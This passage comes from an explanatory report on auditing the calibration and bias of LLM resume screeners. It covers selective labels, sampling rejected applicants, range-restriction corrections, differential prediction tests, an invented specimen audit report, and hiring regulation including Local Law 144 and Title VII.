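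Leniency doesn't seem to be the main reason for the increase at Ashby's customers. Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications* reports that applicants are about 50% less likely to get a first interview than five years ago. If applications per hire have risen 2.9-fold over the same period, employers interview about 46% more people per hire. That is close to Ashby's 52%, which suggests that the growth in applications more than offset stricter screening. These are averages, however, so some employers could have adopted lenient LLM screeners while others became much stricter.

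Ashby also reports that interviewed candidates are more likely to receive an offer than in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with employers interviewing 46% more people for each hire, which should have reduced the share of interviewees hired by about a third. A large rise in declined offers could explain the difference, but Gem reports an acceptance rate of 82%, the highest since 2021. Perhaps Ashby's figures refer to different stages, such as an initial phone call and a later interview. If so, recruiters could be meeting more unsuitable applicants while the managers who interview finalists are meeting fewer.

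The cause of the growth in applications is also uncertain. Applicants can use AI to apply for more jobs, but a weak labor market would have the same effect. SAP, whose subsidiary SmartRecruiters sells hiring software, says applications per early-career opening have doubled since 2021 and attributes part of the rise to the wider economy. Metaview, which sells AI tools to recruiters, acknowledges it can't separate the effect of AI-written applications from the effect of changes in which employers are in its data.

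None of these vendors' figures compares employers that adopted an LLM screener with similar employers that didn't, or shows how many interviewees were qualified, as judged by a consistent outcome measure. Without that count, a rise in interviews per hire could reflect worse screening or an employer that wants each finalist to meet more people.

Employers probably have much of the necessary information in their records, including pass rates, interview results and calendar entries. But no audit rule discussed here requires them to publish it, and most don't. The benchmarks that SHRM (2026) highlights from more than 4,600 organizations cover cost per hire, openings per recruiter and time to fill a job, none of which shows how often interviewers meet unqualified candidates. Researchers also have trouble getting the records. In HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, Aylin Caliskan,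 a coauthor of the experiment on biased advice, says access to real-world hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive and raises privacy concerns.

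## Measuring calibration when rejected applicants have no outcomes

An auditor with full access to an employer's records would still find no interview results for the applicants the tool rejected. Calibration is easy to measure when every applicant has an outcome, so it helps to start with that case.

### Calculating calibration from complete data

The auditor first fixes the outcome measure, such as passing the first interview, before looking at any results, so that the vendor can't pick a flattering one. Interviewers shouldn't see the scores, because a high score might make them more generous. The auditor then groups applicants into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share who passed. The result is a reliability table. In this invented example, an employer interviews all 1,000 applicants:

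| Score | Applicants | Passed the interview | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 20 | 5% | 5 points |
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 200 | 70 | 35% | 15 points |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 points |

Every score is too high. The expected calibration error, the weighted average of these gaps, is:

0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 10 points

The auditor can calculate the Brier score without grouping applicants into bands. The auditor counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, squares the difference between each applicant's score and result, and averages the squares. Someone who scored 80% and passed contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who scored 80% and failed contributes 0.64. The average here is 0.149, and a perfect tool would get 0.

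If the tool gave every applicant the base rate of 21%, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.166. The Brier score also depends on the base rate, so an auditor can't use it to compare tools at different employers. In a pool where only 5% would pass, giving everyone a score of 5% produces a Brier score of 0.048, which looks excellent. Neither measure shows whether the tool's scores are too high or too low, so the auditor should publish the table as well.

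Small samples also make the calibration error look worse than it is. With 25 outcomes in a band and a true rate of 50%, a perfectly calibrated tool would show an average gap of about 8 points by chance.

If an LLM screener's score isn't a probability, there is no stated rate to check. The auditor can still tabulate the observed rate at each score to see whether it rises with the score and is similar across groups. The employer could then show recruiters the observed rate instead of the original score.

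### How missing outcomes mislead

Most researchers now call missing outcomes "selective labels", the name Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave them in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is a known outcome, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines who has one. In their example, a judge must grant bail before the court can learn whether a defendant returns for trial.

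Suppose the employer in the example interviews only applicants with scores of 50% or more. The auditor has 300 outcomes, 130 of them passes. The bottom two rows of the table are correct, but the other two are empty, and the calibration error for the people interviewed is 17 points instead of 10. The auditor can't tell from the data that 80 of the 700 rejected applicants would have passed. As far as the auditor knows, the base rate could be anywhere from 13%, if none of them would have passed, to 83%, if all of them would.

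According to Li and colleagues, developers often take the shortcut of treating everyone who wasn't interviewed as unqualified. In the example, this would raise the calibration error to 18 points. It also counts every rejection as correct, so it can never show that the tool is rejecting good applicants. Li and colleagues add that other researchers have found that models trained this way are more biased against racial minorities.

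An audit can misjudge even the scores above the cutoff if recruiters choose which of those applicants to interview. Of the 200 people who scored 50%, 70 (35%) would pass an interview. Suppose recruiters use portfolios, which the tool didn't use, to choose 80 of the 200 to interview, and 48 pass. The auditor sees a pass rate of 60% and concludes that the score is 10 points too low, when it is actually 15 points too high.

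The same problem can distort comparisons between groups. If recruiters hold women to a stricter standard than men, the women they interview will be better than the average woman with the same score. The tool will then seem to underrate women even if its scores mean the same for both sexes.

Missing outcomes also make it hard to judge a replacement tool. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls evaluating an AI system for a company that made very small loans. He could check repayment for people whom loan officers had approved and the AI would have refused, but people whom the officers had refused and the AI would have approved had no loans to repay. In hiring, suppose a new tool would select 300 applicants, and the employer has already interviewed 180 of them, of whom 90 passed. Nobody knows how many of the other 120 would pass, so the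 new tool's precision could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which everyone the model accepts has the same characteristics and outcome, so the data contain nothing about anyone else, however long the model runs.

### Interviewing some of the rejected applicants

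The most direct remedy is to interview a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected. Suppose the employer interviews 40 of the 400 applicants who scored 10%, and 30 of the 300 who scored 30%. Two people pass from the first group and six from the second. Because the employer interviewed one in ten from each group, the auditor multiplies by ten and estimates that 20 and 60 would have passed, which matches the full table.

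Random selection makes this estimate trustworthy because the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about applicants' hidden strengths. But most of the people invited have to turn up, and interviewers mustn't know who came from the random sample. Even then, two passes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%, so this sample couldn't show that a score of 10% is too high.

Using the earlier figures of $500 per interview and $2,000 per qualified candidate, the 70 additional interviews cost $35,000 and find eight candidates worth $16,000, so the employer pays a net $19,000 for the information. It could learn more per dollar by sampling heavily just below the cutoff, where a wrong score is most likely to change a decision. If it interviewed 60 of the 300 people who scored 30% and 20 of the 400 who scored 10%, each interviewee would represent five people in the higher band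 and 20 in the lower one. Everybody must still have some chance of selection, or part of the table will stay empty.

The exploration bonus that Li and colleagues tested selects people because they are unusual. An auditor can't treat them as typical of everyone rejected, so the bonus can't replace a random sample.

An employer trying out a tool can score all its applicants and hide the scores from the people who choose the interviewees. Some low scorers will then get interviews through the normal hiring process. Recruiters' preferences still affect who has an outcome, but the tool's cutoff doesn't. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, an older employment test, in which employers never saw applicants' results.

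### Inferring outcomes from similar applicants

If the employer won't interview anyone below the cutoff, the auditor has to infer those applicants' results from other people's. Li and colleagues did so by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled many rejected applicants. This works only if the data include everything important that recruiters saw and every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, gives exact estimates under these two assumptions but only a range of possible values without them.

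The assumption that every applicant has some chance of an interview was reasonable at the firm Li and colleagues studied, because human recruiters are inconsistent. Every applicant their models selected had an estimated chance above zero. A software cutoff removes this inconsistency. If nobody with a score of 49% ever gets an interview, the data contain no interviewee with that score who could be given more weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable even for human decisions, since people every expert would reject never appear in the data.

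### Using differences in strictness

An auditor who suspects that recruiters see hidden strengths can use differences in how many applicants they interview. Suppose the employer randomly assigns applicants to two recruiters, and each receives 100 people with the same score. The strict recruiter interviews 20, of whom 12 pass, and the lenient one interviews 40, of whom 20 pass. If the lenient recruiter would also have interviewed everyone the strict one chose, eight of the 20 additional people interviewed were qualified, a rate of 40%.

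Even the lenient recruiter turned down the other 60 people. If they would also pass at a rate of 40%, the true rate for this score is 44%. If none would pass, it is 20%. The auditor has to assume how quickly quality falls, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out which assumptions would give an exact answer and calls them overly strong.

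Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in strictness to compare a model with human decision-makers, which requires less guesswork. An auditor using their method, called contraction, would start with the 40 people the lenient recruiter interviewed and remove the 20 with the lowest scores from the tool being tested. This would have to be a different tool from the current one, which gave all the applicants in the example the same score. If 15 of the remaining 20 passed, compared with the strict recruiter's 12, the tool would have chosen better, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether its percentages were right.

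A randomized trial can also show whether a tool helps recruiters, even though many outcomes are missing. D'Amour explains Ben-Michael and colleagues' proof of this. Suppose an employer randomly divides 2,000 applicants in half. Recruiters who see the tool's advice interview 100 people from one half and find 40 who are qualified. Recruiters who don't see it interview 100 from the other half and find 30. Random assignment gives the halves about the same number of qualified people, so the recruiters with the tool must have missed about ten fewer, whatever that number is. The trial gives good evidence about the tool's usefulness, but again not about its calibration.

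Constructed test cases avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researcher decides in advance who is qualified. To check quickly for prior mismatch, an auditor could build a pool in which 5% of the resumes meet the requirements and count how many the tool passes. But *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* describes good results on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for validity in real use. These tests can't show how many real applicants with a given score would pass an interview.

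### Corrections from personnel psychology

Personnel psychologists call a related problem range restriction. Employees' test scores vary less than applicants' scores, because the employer has already rejected people. A narrower range of scores weakens the correlation between the test and job performance, even if the test works well among applicants. The usual correction starts with *U*, the spread (standard deviation) of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those selected. If *r* is the correlation among those selected:

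corrected correlation = r·U / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

Sackett and colleagues calculate that if an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants. *U*, the ratio of the applicants' spread to that of those hired, is then 1.67, and the correction raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.40.

Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers have often used corrections of this size where they don't apply. In most validity studies, researchers test current employees, who were hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores are related. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread of test scores among employees would normally be at least 90% of the spread among applicants. The correction would then raise a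 correlation of 0.25 to no more than about 0.28.

One of their examples is a 2003 review of 120 European studies of cognitive ability tests. It took its range correction from 20 of the studies and applied it to all 120, although 78% of them had tested current employees. Together with a correction for unreliable performance measures, this raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. After reviewing evidence on many selection methods, Sackett and colleagues lowered most of the estimates they revised by 0.10 to 0.20. They recommend not correcting studies of current employees without credible information about the range, because they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate.

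*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes this advice. Other critics say the advice rests on subjective decisions that make tests of general mental ability look less useful than they are. Both sides accept that range restriction can be severe when an employer selects people by the test itself, which is usual with an automated screener.

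Even then, an auditor shouldn't calculate the correction from the tool's pass rate alone, because that assumes nothing else affected selection. Sackett and colleagues give the example of 174 colleges that admitted 62% of their applicants on average. If they had selected on SAT scores alone, *U* would have been 1.54, but it was 1.2.

A more basic limitation is that the formula corrects a correlation, which measures how well scores track performance, not whether the predicted percentages are right. The formula also assumes that scores and performance follow the same straight line below the cutoff as above it. An auditor would have no evidence for that without outcomes for some applicants who scored below the cutoff.

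### When the outcome measure is biased

Even outcomes recorded for every applicant may reflect the biases of the people who produced them, as in the earlier example of interviewers who passed too few women. Job offers and performance ratings also depend on people's judgment.

Some research treats the employer's decision as the correct answer. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) defines a false positive as a candidate whom the algorithm expects the employer to hire but the employer rejects. By that definition, a tool that correctly predicted all of a prejudiced manager's decisions would have no errors.

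The choice of outcome can change who gets an interview. A hire requires both an offer and an acceptance. When Li and colleagues trained their predictive model on offers instead of hires, the Black and Hispanic share of the people it selected fell from about 4% to under 2%.

Later outcomes are usually closer to what the employer cares about, but fewer people have them. The firm in that study hired only about one in ten interviewees, so an auditor using performance ratings there would have at most a tenth as many outcomes as one using interview results, and would have to account for one more round of selection.

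An auditor can't detect this kind of bias by studying the same records more closely. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the outcome with an alternative one, or running a dedicated experiment. An employer could ask a second panel to grade anonymized work samples from the same candidates. If women did as well as men on the work samples but failed the interview more often, the auditor would have reason to distrust the interview results, though the two assessments could also measure different skills.

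### Testing for differential prediction

Personnel psychologists have a standard test for whether a score predicts equally well for two groups. T. Anne Cleary proposed it in 1968 in a study of college admissions tests. Under the Cleary model, a test is biased if one prediction line for everybody consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for one group. The researcher fits this equation, in which *group* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other:

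performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

If *c* and *d* are both zero, the same line fits both groups. If only *c* differs from zero, one group does better than the other by the same amount at every score. If *d* differs from zero, the score is a stronger predictor in one group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as passing an interview, the researcher would use logistic regression, which predicts probabilities. The test is close to a check of calibration within groups, but it compares the groups with each other and doesn't check whether a stated percentage is right.

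Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that a test could satisfy the Cleary model and still be unfair to the lower-scoring group. In the earlier example with accurate scores, 44% of group A and 32% of group B were qualified, but the tool advanced 40% of A and only 20% of B. Thorndike thought each group's selection rate should be proportional to the share of the group who could succeed. By that standard, the tool is unfair to group B, which gets 63 places for every 100 qualified people, while group A gets 91.

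Another objection is that random error in a test can look like bias. Suppose true ability averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and performance depends only on ability. The test is equally precise for both groups, with ability accounting for 80% of the variation in scores within each group and luck for 20%. Among people who score 55, average ability is 56 in group A and 54 in group B. A 55 is below group A's average and above group B's, so the people who get it have had, on average, slightly bad luck in group A and slightly good luck in group B. A single prediction line for both groups would therefore overpredict group B's performance, and under the Cleary model the test would count as biased in that group's favor. A more precise test would shrink the difference. For an auditor checking calibration, though, the gap is real whatever its cause, because people with the same score do perform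 differently depending on their group.

The model also depends on a fair measure of performance. If a test underrated group B by four points and supervisors marked the same people down by four points, the errors would cancel and *c* would be zero. The auditor would find no bias in either the test or the ratings.

### How many outcomes an auditor needs

The number of outcomes needed for one band depends on the true pass rate, *p*, and the margin of error. At 95% confidence:

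n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

For a true rate of 50% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384 outcomes. A margin of 10 points requires only 96. To estimate the difference between two groups to within 5 points, the auditor needs about 768 outcomes from each. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, with ten interviews per opening, collecting 384 outcomes would take about 38 openings, even if every interviewee had the same score.

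A worked example of a resume screener from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection shows how hard it would be to measure calibration for small groups. The example lists 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, of whom the tool moved 18 forward. If all 18 had interview results and fell in the same score band, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points. If they were split equally between two bands, it would be about 33 points for each band. The auditor would need 21 times as much data to reach 384 outcomes in a single band, and the example already combines several employers' records. Under the city's rule, the auditor could leave this group out of the impact ratios because it makes up 1.6% of the applicants.

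The tool advanced 1,222 people, enough for about three score bands if the auditor ignores race and sex. Covering all seven racial and ethnic categories in four bands could require nearly 11,000 outcomes.

Some audits need less precision. Roy and colleagues recommend that employers calibrate LLM screeners on their own jobs, possibly with small pilot studies. With 50 outcomes in a score band, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to discover that applicants who score 70% pass only 30% of the time. It may also be small enough to decide whether to interview applicants in that band. With the earlier cost-based cutoff of 25%, an observed rate of 50% justifies an interview whether the true rate is 40% or 60%.

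For small groups, an auditor could use wider bands or combine a group's results with everyone else's. Suppose six of the 18 Native American interviewees pass, or 33%, compared with 50% of all interviewees with the same score. The auditor might add the equivalent of 36 average interviewees, which gives 24 passes out of 54, or 44%. This estimate is less vulnerable to chance, but if the tool really overrates the group by 17 points, the audit would report an error of only about 6.

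Pooling across employers provides more outcomes from the group itself, but it can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist at any employer. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 50%, a strict employer passes 30% of every group and a lenient one passes 70%. White applicants apply to both in equal numbers, so half of them pass overall, and the score looks calibrated for them. Of 40 Native American applicants, 30 apply to the strict employer and ten to the lenient one. Nine pass at the first and seven at the second, an overall rate of 40%. In the pooled data, the tool appears to overrate Native American applicants by 10 points, although each employer passes both groups at the same rate.

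The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing groups within each employer and then averaging the differences. But that requires records that identify the employer, a similar outcome measure at each one, and enough members of the group at the same employers as everyone else. If one employer counts a phone call as the first interview and another counts a day of technical tests, a pass at one doesn't mean the same as a pass at the other, and combining them gives a larger sample that doesn't measure any single outcome.

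## What an audit standard covering calibration would require

A standard that covered calibration could keep New York's impact ratios and add data on what happened to applicants after the tool scored them. Employers could take most of this data from their own records, such as how many people they interviewed at each score and how many of those passed. They would also have to interview some of the applicants the tool rejected, which would be the most expensive part.

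### What the auditor would report

| Item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A written statement of what the score predicts | Scores that nobody could check against an outcome |
| Observed pass rate in each score band, by job family and demographic group, with a margin of error | Scores that are too high or too low, for everyone or for one group |
| Local base rate, the rate the tool assumed, and any correction | Prior mismatch |
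| Precision, interviews per qualified candidate, and interviewers' hours | Cost shifting |
| Estimated number of qualified applicants rejected | A cutoff that is too strict, or a tool that misses good people |
| Results at the employer's actual cutoff | Disparities and errors that the median hides |
| Impact ratio for each job | Unequal selection, including by calibrated scores designed to discriminate |

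The written statement must name a result that the auditor can check, such as "will pass a structured first interview within 60 days" rather than "strong match." An employer that later decides to judge the tool by job performance needs a new statement and a new table of pass rates.

The auditor can often calculate an impact ratio for a single job because it uses every applicant. Observed pass rates use only the people interviewed, so the auditor will usually have to combine similar jobs that share an interview format to get enough data. The auditor should still report each job's base rate separately, since base rates can differ widely, as they did in Sood's data on startups.

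A fixed limit on calibration error, such as five points, would be easy to enforce but would often penalize errors that don't change the employer's decision. With the earlier break-even point of 25%, a score of 30% that should be 20% matters more than a score of 90% that should be 75%, because only the first error crosses the break-even point. The auditor could instead flag any band whose stated score and observed pass rate fall on opposite sides of that point.

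### Additional tests for LLM screeners

Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompt and answer format. A vendor's test of the underlying model therefore can't replace a test of the employer's own setup.

The auditor should run the same applications several times and report how often the decision changes. If a tool passes a particular resume 70% of the time, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The auditor should also reword the prompt without changing its meaning, and change the order of the applicants if the tool compares them with each other.

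A new model or prompt should trigger a new audit, but the employer wouldn't have to wait months for the first results. It could use the new version to score stored applications from people it has already interviewed and compare those scores with the interview results the same day. The employer would learn little about people the old tool rejected, except any it interviewed as part of a random sample. The check also can't cover a change in the applicant pool, because that requires recent applicants and their results.

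These requirements won't work unless the audit identifies which version of the tool it tested. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits they studied, and they had difficulty interpreting changes between 2023 and 2024 without version numbers.

### A specimen report

In this invented example, an employer uses an LLM to screen applicants for customer support jobs. Over six months, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The employer interviews all 800 people who score above the cutoff, plus a random sample of 120 of the 1,200 the tool rejected. A real report would also cover race and individual jobs.

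| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Passing a structured first interview within 60 days |
| System audited | Version 3.2, January prompt, one run per applicant |
| Selection rates at the actual cutoff of 60% | Men 42%, women 38% |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.90 |
| Precision | 35%; the scores implied 72.5% |
| Interviews per qualified candidate | 2.9; the scores implied 1.4 |
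| Interviewers' hours | 800 for applicants moved forward, 120 for the random sample |
| Base rate | About 18% (16–22%); the vendor's test data had 50% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | About 90 (50–170), out of about 370 qualified applicants |
| Repeat runs | 7% of applicants changed sides of the cutoff in five runs |
| Reworded prompt | 11% of decisions changed |
| Order of applicants | Not applicable; the tool scores one resume at a time |
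| Finding | Meets the four-fifths rule; scores are not calibrated |

| Average score | Applicants | Interviewed | Passed | Observed pass rate (95% range) | Men | Women | Score after base-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 400 | 180 | 45% (40–50%) | 40% | 50% | 47% |
| 65% | 400 | 400 | 98 | 24.5% (21–29%) | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 600 | 60 | 6 | 10% (5–20%) | Too few | Too few | 13% |
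| 15% | 600 | 60 | 3 | 5% (2–14%) | Too few | Too few | 4% |

Every score is too high, by 10 to about 40 points. A summary under Local Law 144 would not show this. It would show the selection rates and the ratio of 0.90, which most readers would take as good news. Most of the error is prior mismatch, since correcting for the local base rate brings three of the four scores close to the observed rates and leaves the 65% band about five points too high. Because the base rate came from these same interviews, the auditor should also test the corrected scores on the next group of applicants.

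With the earlier figures of $500 per interview and $2,000 per qualified candidate, the 400 interviews in the 65% band cost $200,000 and yield candidates worth $196,000. If the scores had been right, they would have yielded candidates worth $520,000.

Women also pass more often than men with the same score, by 10 percentage points in each of the top two bands. Each gap alone is close to what chance could produce, but combining the bands gives a margin of error of about six points. The tool is probably underrating women relative to men.

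### Who would do what

The vendor knows the base rate in its test data and the employer knows the one in its own applicant pool, but neither knows the other's. The vendor should therefore write the statement of what the score predicts, disclose the base rate and jobs in its test data, keep a version log, and warn customers before it changes the tool. It should also give the auditor each applicant's score and a way to submit test applications.

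The employer chooses the cutoff, interviews the random sample, and records interview results and hours. It should hide the scores from interviewers. The auditor fixes the method before seeing any results, matches scores to outcomes, and signs the finding. ISO 10667, an international standard for workplace assessments, divides duties similarly, with one part for the client and another for the service provider.

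These duties alone wouldn't make the vendor pay for wasted interviews. An employer could write the promised precision into the contract and make part of the fee depend on it. The vendor might then recommend a very strict cutoff, so the contract should also limit how many qualified applicants the tool may reject.

### Standards that already contain parts of this

The federal Uniform Guidelines have the most developed method for showing that a selection procedure relates to the job, though they require it only where there is adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that rescission would remove the accepted way to prove job-relatedness while leaving employers liable under Title VII. Courts might still find the guidelines'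 principles persuasive.

SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, asked federal agencies to keep the guidelines or immediately replace them with uniform guidance. A separate EEOC proposal could do more damage to calibration audits because it would end the duty to keep validation documents and records for analyzing selection by race, sex and ethnicity, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Without those records, an auditor can't check calibration within groups. EEOC Commissioner Kotagal argued that validation studies would still need demographic data under the plan to abolish the EEO-1 form, according to Seyfarth, another law firm.

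SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* cover job analysis, validity evidence and predictive bias. Its 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments add that scores should be consistent when someone is assessed again. An LLM screener could fail this test by scoring the same applicant differently on repeat runs. Personnel psychologists have long used expectancy charts, which show the share of people who succeed at each score level and so contain most of what an auditor needs for a calibration table.

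General AI standards are less specific. NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023. Developers who follow it show that their system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they built it. A vendor following it would have to disclose that half the people in its test data were qualified. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, so a company could be certified without meeting any particular level of accuracy.

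The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on accuracy, bias and quality management to support the EU AI Act. Once the EU has formally cited a standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the act. The drafts have to suit many kinds of high-risk system, so they are unlikely to specify an outcome measure for hiring.

The closest precedent is in banking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models, whether banks built them or bought them. The guidance called for banks to compare forecasts with actual outcomes, monitor models after installing them, and have people independent of the developers challenge the results. Banks have missing outcomes too, but they lose money when their models underestimate defaults,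 so they have more reason than hiring vendors to check for errors.

### Proposals to reform Local Law 144

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. Employers would register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and the agency would publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. Auditors would explain how they combined data and show how much missing demographic data could change each ratio. These changes would fix many of the problems with published audits, but none of the ten requires data on applicants' later results.

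Galdon Clavell and González Sendino come closer. They object that a model's output shows who ranked highly but not who received or accepted an offer. They want developers and employers to document every stage of hiring. They also want auditors to use only data from the previous 12 months, including some from New York hiring, and to stop excluding groups that make up less than 2% of applicants.

Both changes would make the ratios more relevant, but they conflict with the need for enough outcomes. In the specimen, 800 interviews were barely enough to detect a 10-point gap between men and women. A reasonable compromise is to list small groups with their wide margins of error and to combine several years of outcomes as long as the tool and the applicant pool stay the same.

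Researchers at Holistic AI conclude in *Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024) that examining a tool's outputs isn't enough to prevent bias elsewhere in it. They recommend that psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists develop the measures together. Psychologists would be especially useful for the written statement, since they already analyze jobs to decide which traits an assessment should measure.

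*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) contains letters about New York City's law from before it took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked the city to define an adequate audit by factors beyond impact ratios and to set professional standards for auditors. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked how much historical data would be sufficient and whether simulated data would be acceptable. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that the definition of an independent auditor would raise costs and that no universal standards existed for third-party audits.

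*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes checking individual decisions. The method replaces information linked to a protected group with the values of the most favored group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if it changes. On census data, with high income standing in for selection, reviewing 5% of decisions using this method found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

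The method needs only two scores per person and no outcomes, so adding it to an audit would take little work. But a tool that gave everybody a score 30 points too high would pass, because both scores would be wrong by the same amount. Barach didn't test the method on hiring data.

### Objections from employers and vendors

Employers have reason to worry about the cost. According to the National Law Review, federal validation requirements have long made testing programs expensive and hard to defend. In the specimen, the 120 additional interviews cost $60,000 and found nine qualified people worth $18,000. In testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce on a different set of New York City AI bills, Tomkowitz (2026) said that many small businesses are concerned about complying with a patchwork of rules, and that the city should set clear standards before enforcing them (*Committee of the Whole Hearing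 on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

A standard could exempt small employers from the random sample and the breakdown by group. They would rely on the vendor's pooled study instead, but still count how many of their own interviewees passed. Even a few results can expose a large error. If three of 20 interviewees pass, the true rate is probably between 3% and 38%, enough to reject a vendor's forecast of 70%.

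An auditor can still test a score that the vendor says is only a ranking, not a probability. Instead of comparing results with a stated percentage, the auditor could report the observed pass rate among the top 10, 50 and 100 applicants. Many employers also set a cutoff on the score, which means they assume that applicants above it are worth interviewing. The auditor can test that assumption whatever units the score uses.

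Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because a calibration table requires only scores and outcomes, not access to the model's internal workings. Testing prompts and repeat runs does require the ability to submit applications. Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface for running arbitrary tests without seeing the model's parameters.

Privacy matters more when groups are small. If a public table showed that the only Native American applicant in a score band had failed, colleagues might be able to identify that person. The auditor could give the full table to the regulator and publish a version with wider bands. The Future of Privacy Forum also warned that people may not want to disclose their disability, religion or sexual orientation, so extending the audit to more groups would leave more data missing.

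Vendors and employers will also try to manipulate any measure that matters to them. A vendor could make its tool look calibrated by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, so the audit must also show whether high scorers pass more often than low scorers. An employer could raise the tool's measured precision by telling interviewers to pass more people. Checking a later outcome, such as performance after six months, would help expose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems, running the tool alongside the developers and auditors. That would make it riskier to give an auditor selected records.

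Biased interviewers are the most serious difficulty. Structured interviews can reduce the bias but won't remove it, which is a good reason to keep publishing impact ratios even after an employer shows that its scores are calibrated.

Employers might also be afraid of what a calibration audit would show. The law firm Ogletree Deakins advises them to analyze their workforce data through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. A published calibration table would not have that protection, and an applicant could use it in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could reduce this fear by letting courts treat a prompt response to a bad result as evidence in the employer's favor, much as California does for bias testing.

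### The ban on adjusting scores by group

Suppose the employer in the specimen accepts that its tool underrates women relative to men. It could correct each group's scores separately, so that a score of 65% becomes 20% for men and 30% for women. With a break-even point of 25%, the employer would then interview the women with that score and reject the men.

Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate. Congress was responding mainly to the US Employment Service's practice of reporting applicants' results on the General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within their own racial group.

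It isn't settled whether every LLM resume score counts as an employment-related test. Even if some don't, an employer that interviewed women and rejected men with the same score because of their sex would risk an ordinary claim of intentional discrimination. An employer would face the same problem if it used Barach's method to replace applicants' scores with the ones they would have received as members of the favored group. Barach presents the method as a way to detect and explain bias, not as an automatic remedy.

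The ban doesn't prevent an auditor from calculating pass rates by sex or race, and the employer can apply one correction to everyone. In the specimen, the employer could tell recruiters that candidates with a score of 80% have had a 45% chance of passing. That would remove most of the error, but the gap between men and women would remain.

The employer could also raise the cutoff to 70% for everyone. This would eliminate the 400 interviews in the lower band, increase precision from 35% to 45%, and raise the impact ratio to 1.0, but the tool would still underrate women. The higher cutoff would also reject another 98 qualified people, since 30% of the women and 20% of the men in that band are qualified.

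An employer could also replace the tool or give it better information, and courts have allowed some changes of this kind. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court let a county count only some parts of a police exam, chosen partly to reduce the exam's effect on Black applicants, because the county scored everyone the same way. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Ricci* makes it risky to discard results after people have taken a test, but the Court said that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to everyone. Using an audit of past applicants to improve the tool for future ones is therefore safer than rescoring people who have already applied.

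Suppose the tool marks people down too heavily for career breaks. In the 65% band, 20% of the men and 60% of the women have had one. Among both sexes, 40% of the people with a break pass the interview, compared with 15% of those without. These figures produce the observed pass rates of 20% for men and 30% for women. If the vendor corrects how the tool treats career breaks, it can give the same score to men and women with the same history, and the gap in that band disappears without using sex as an input.

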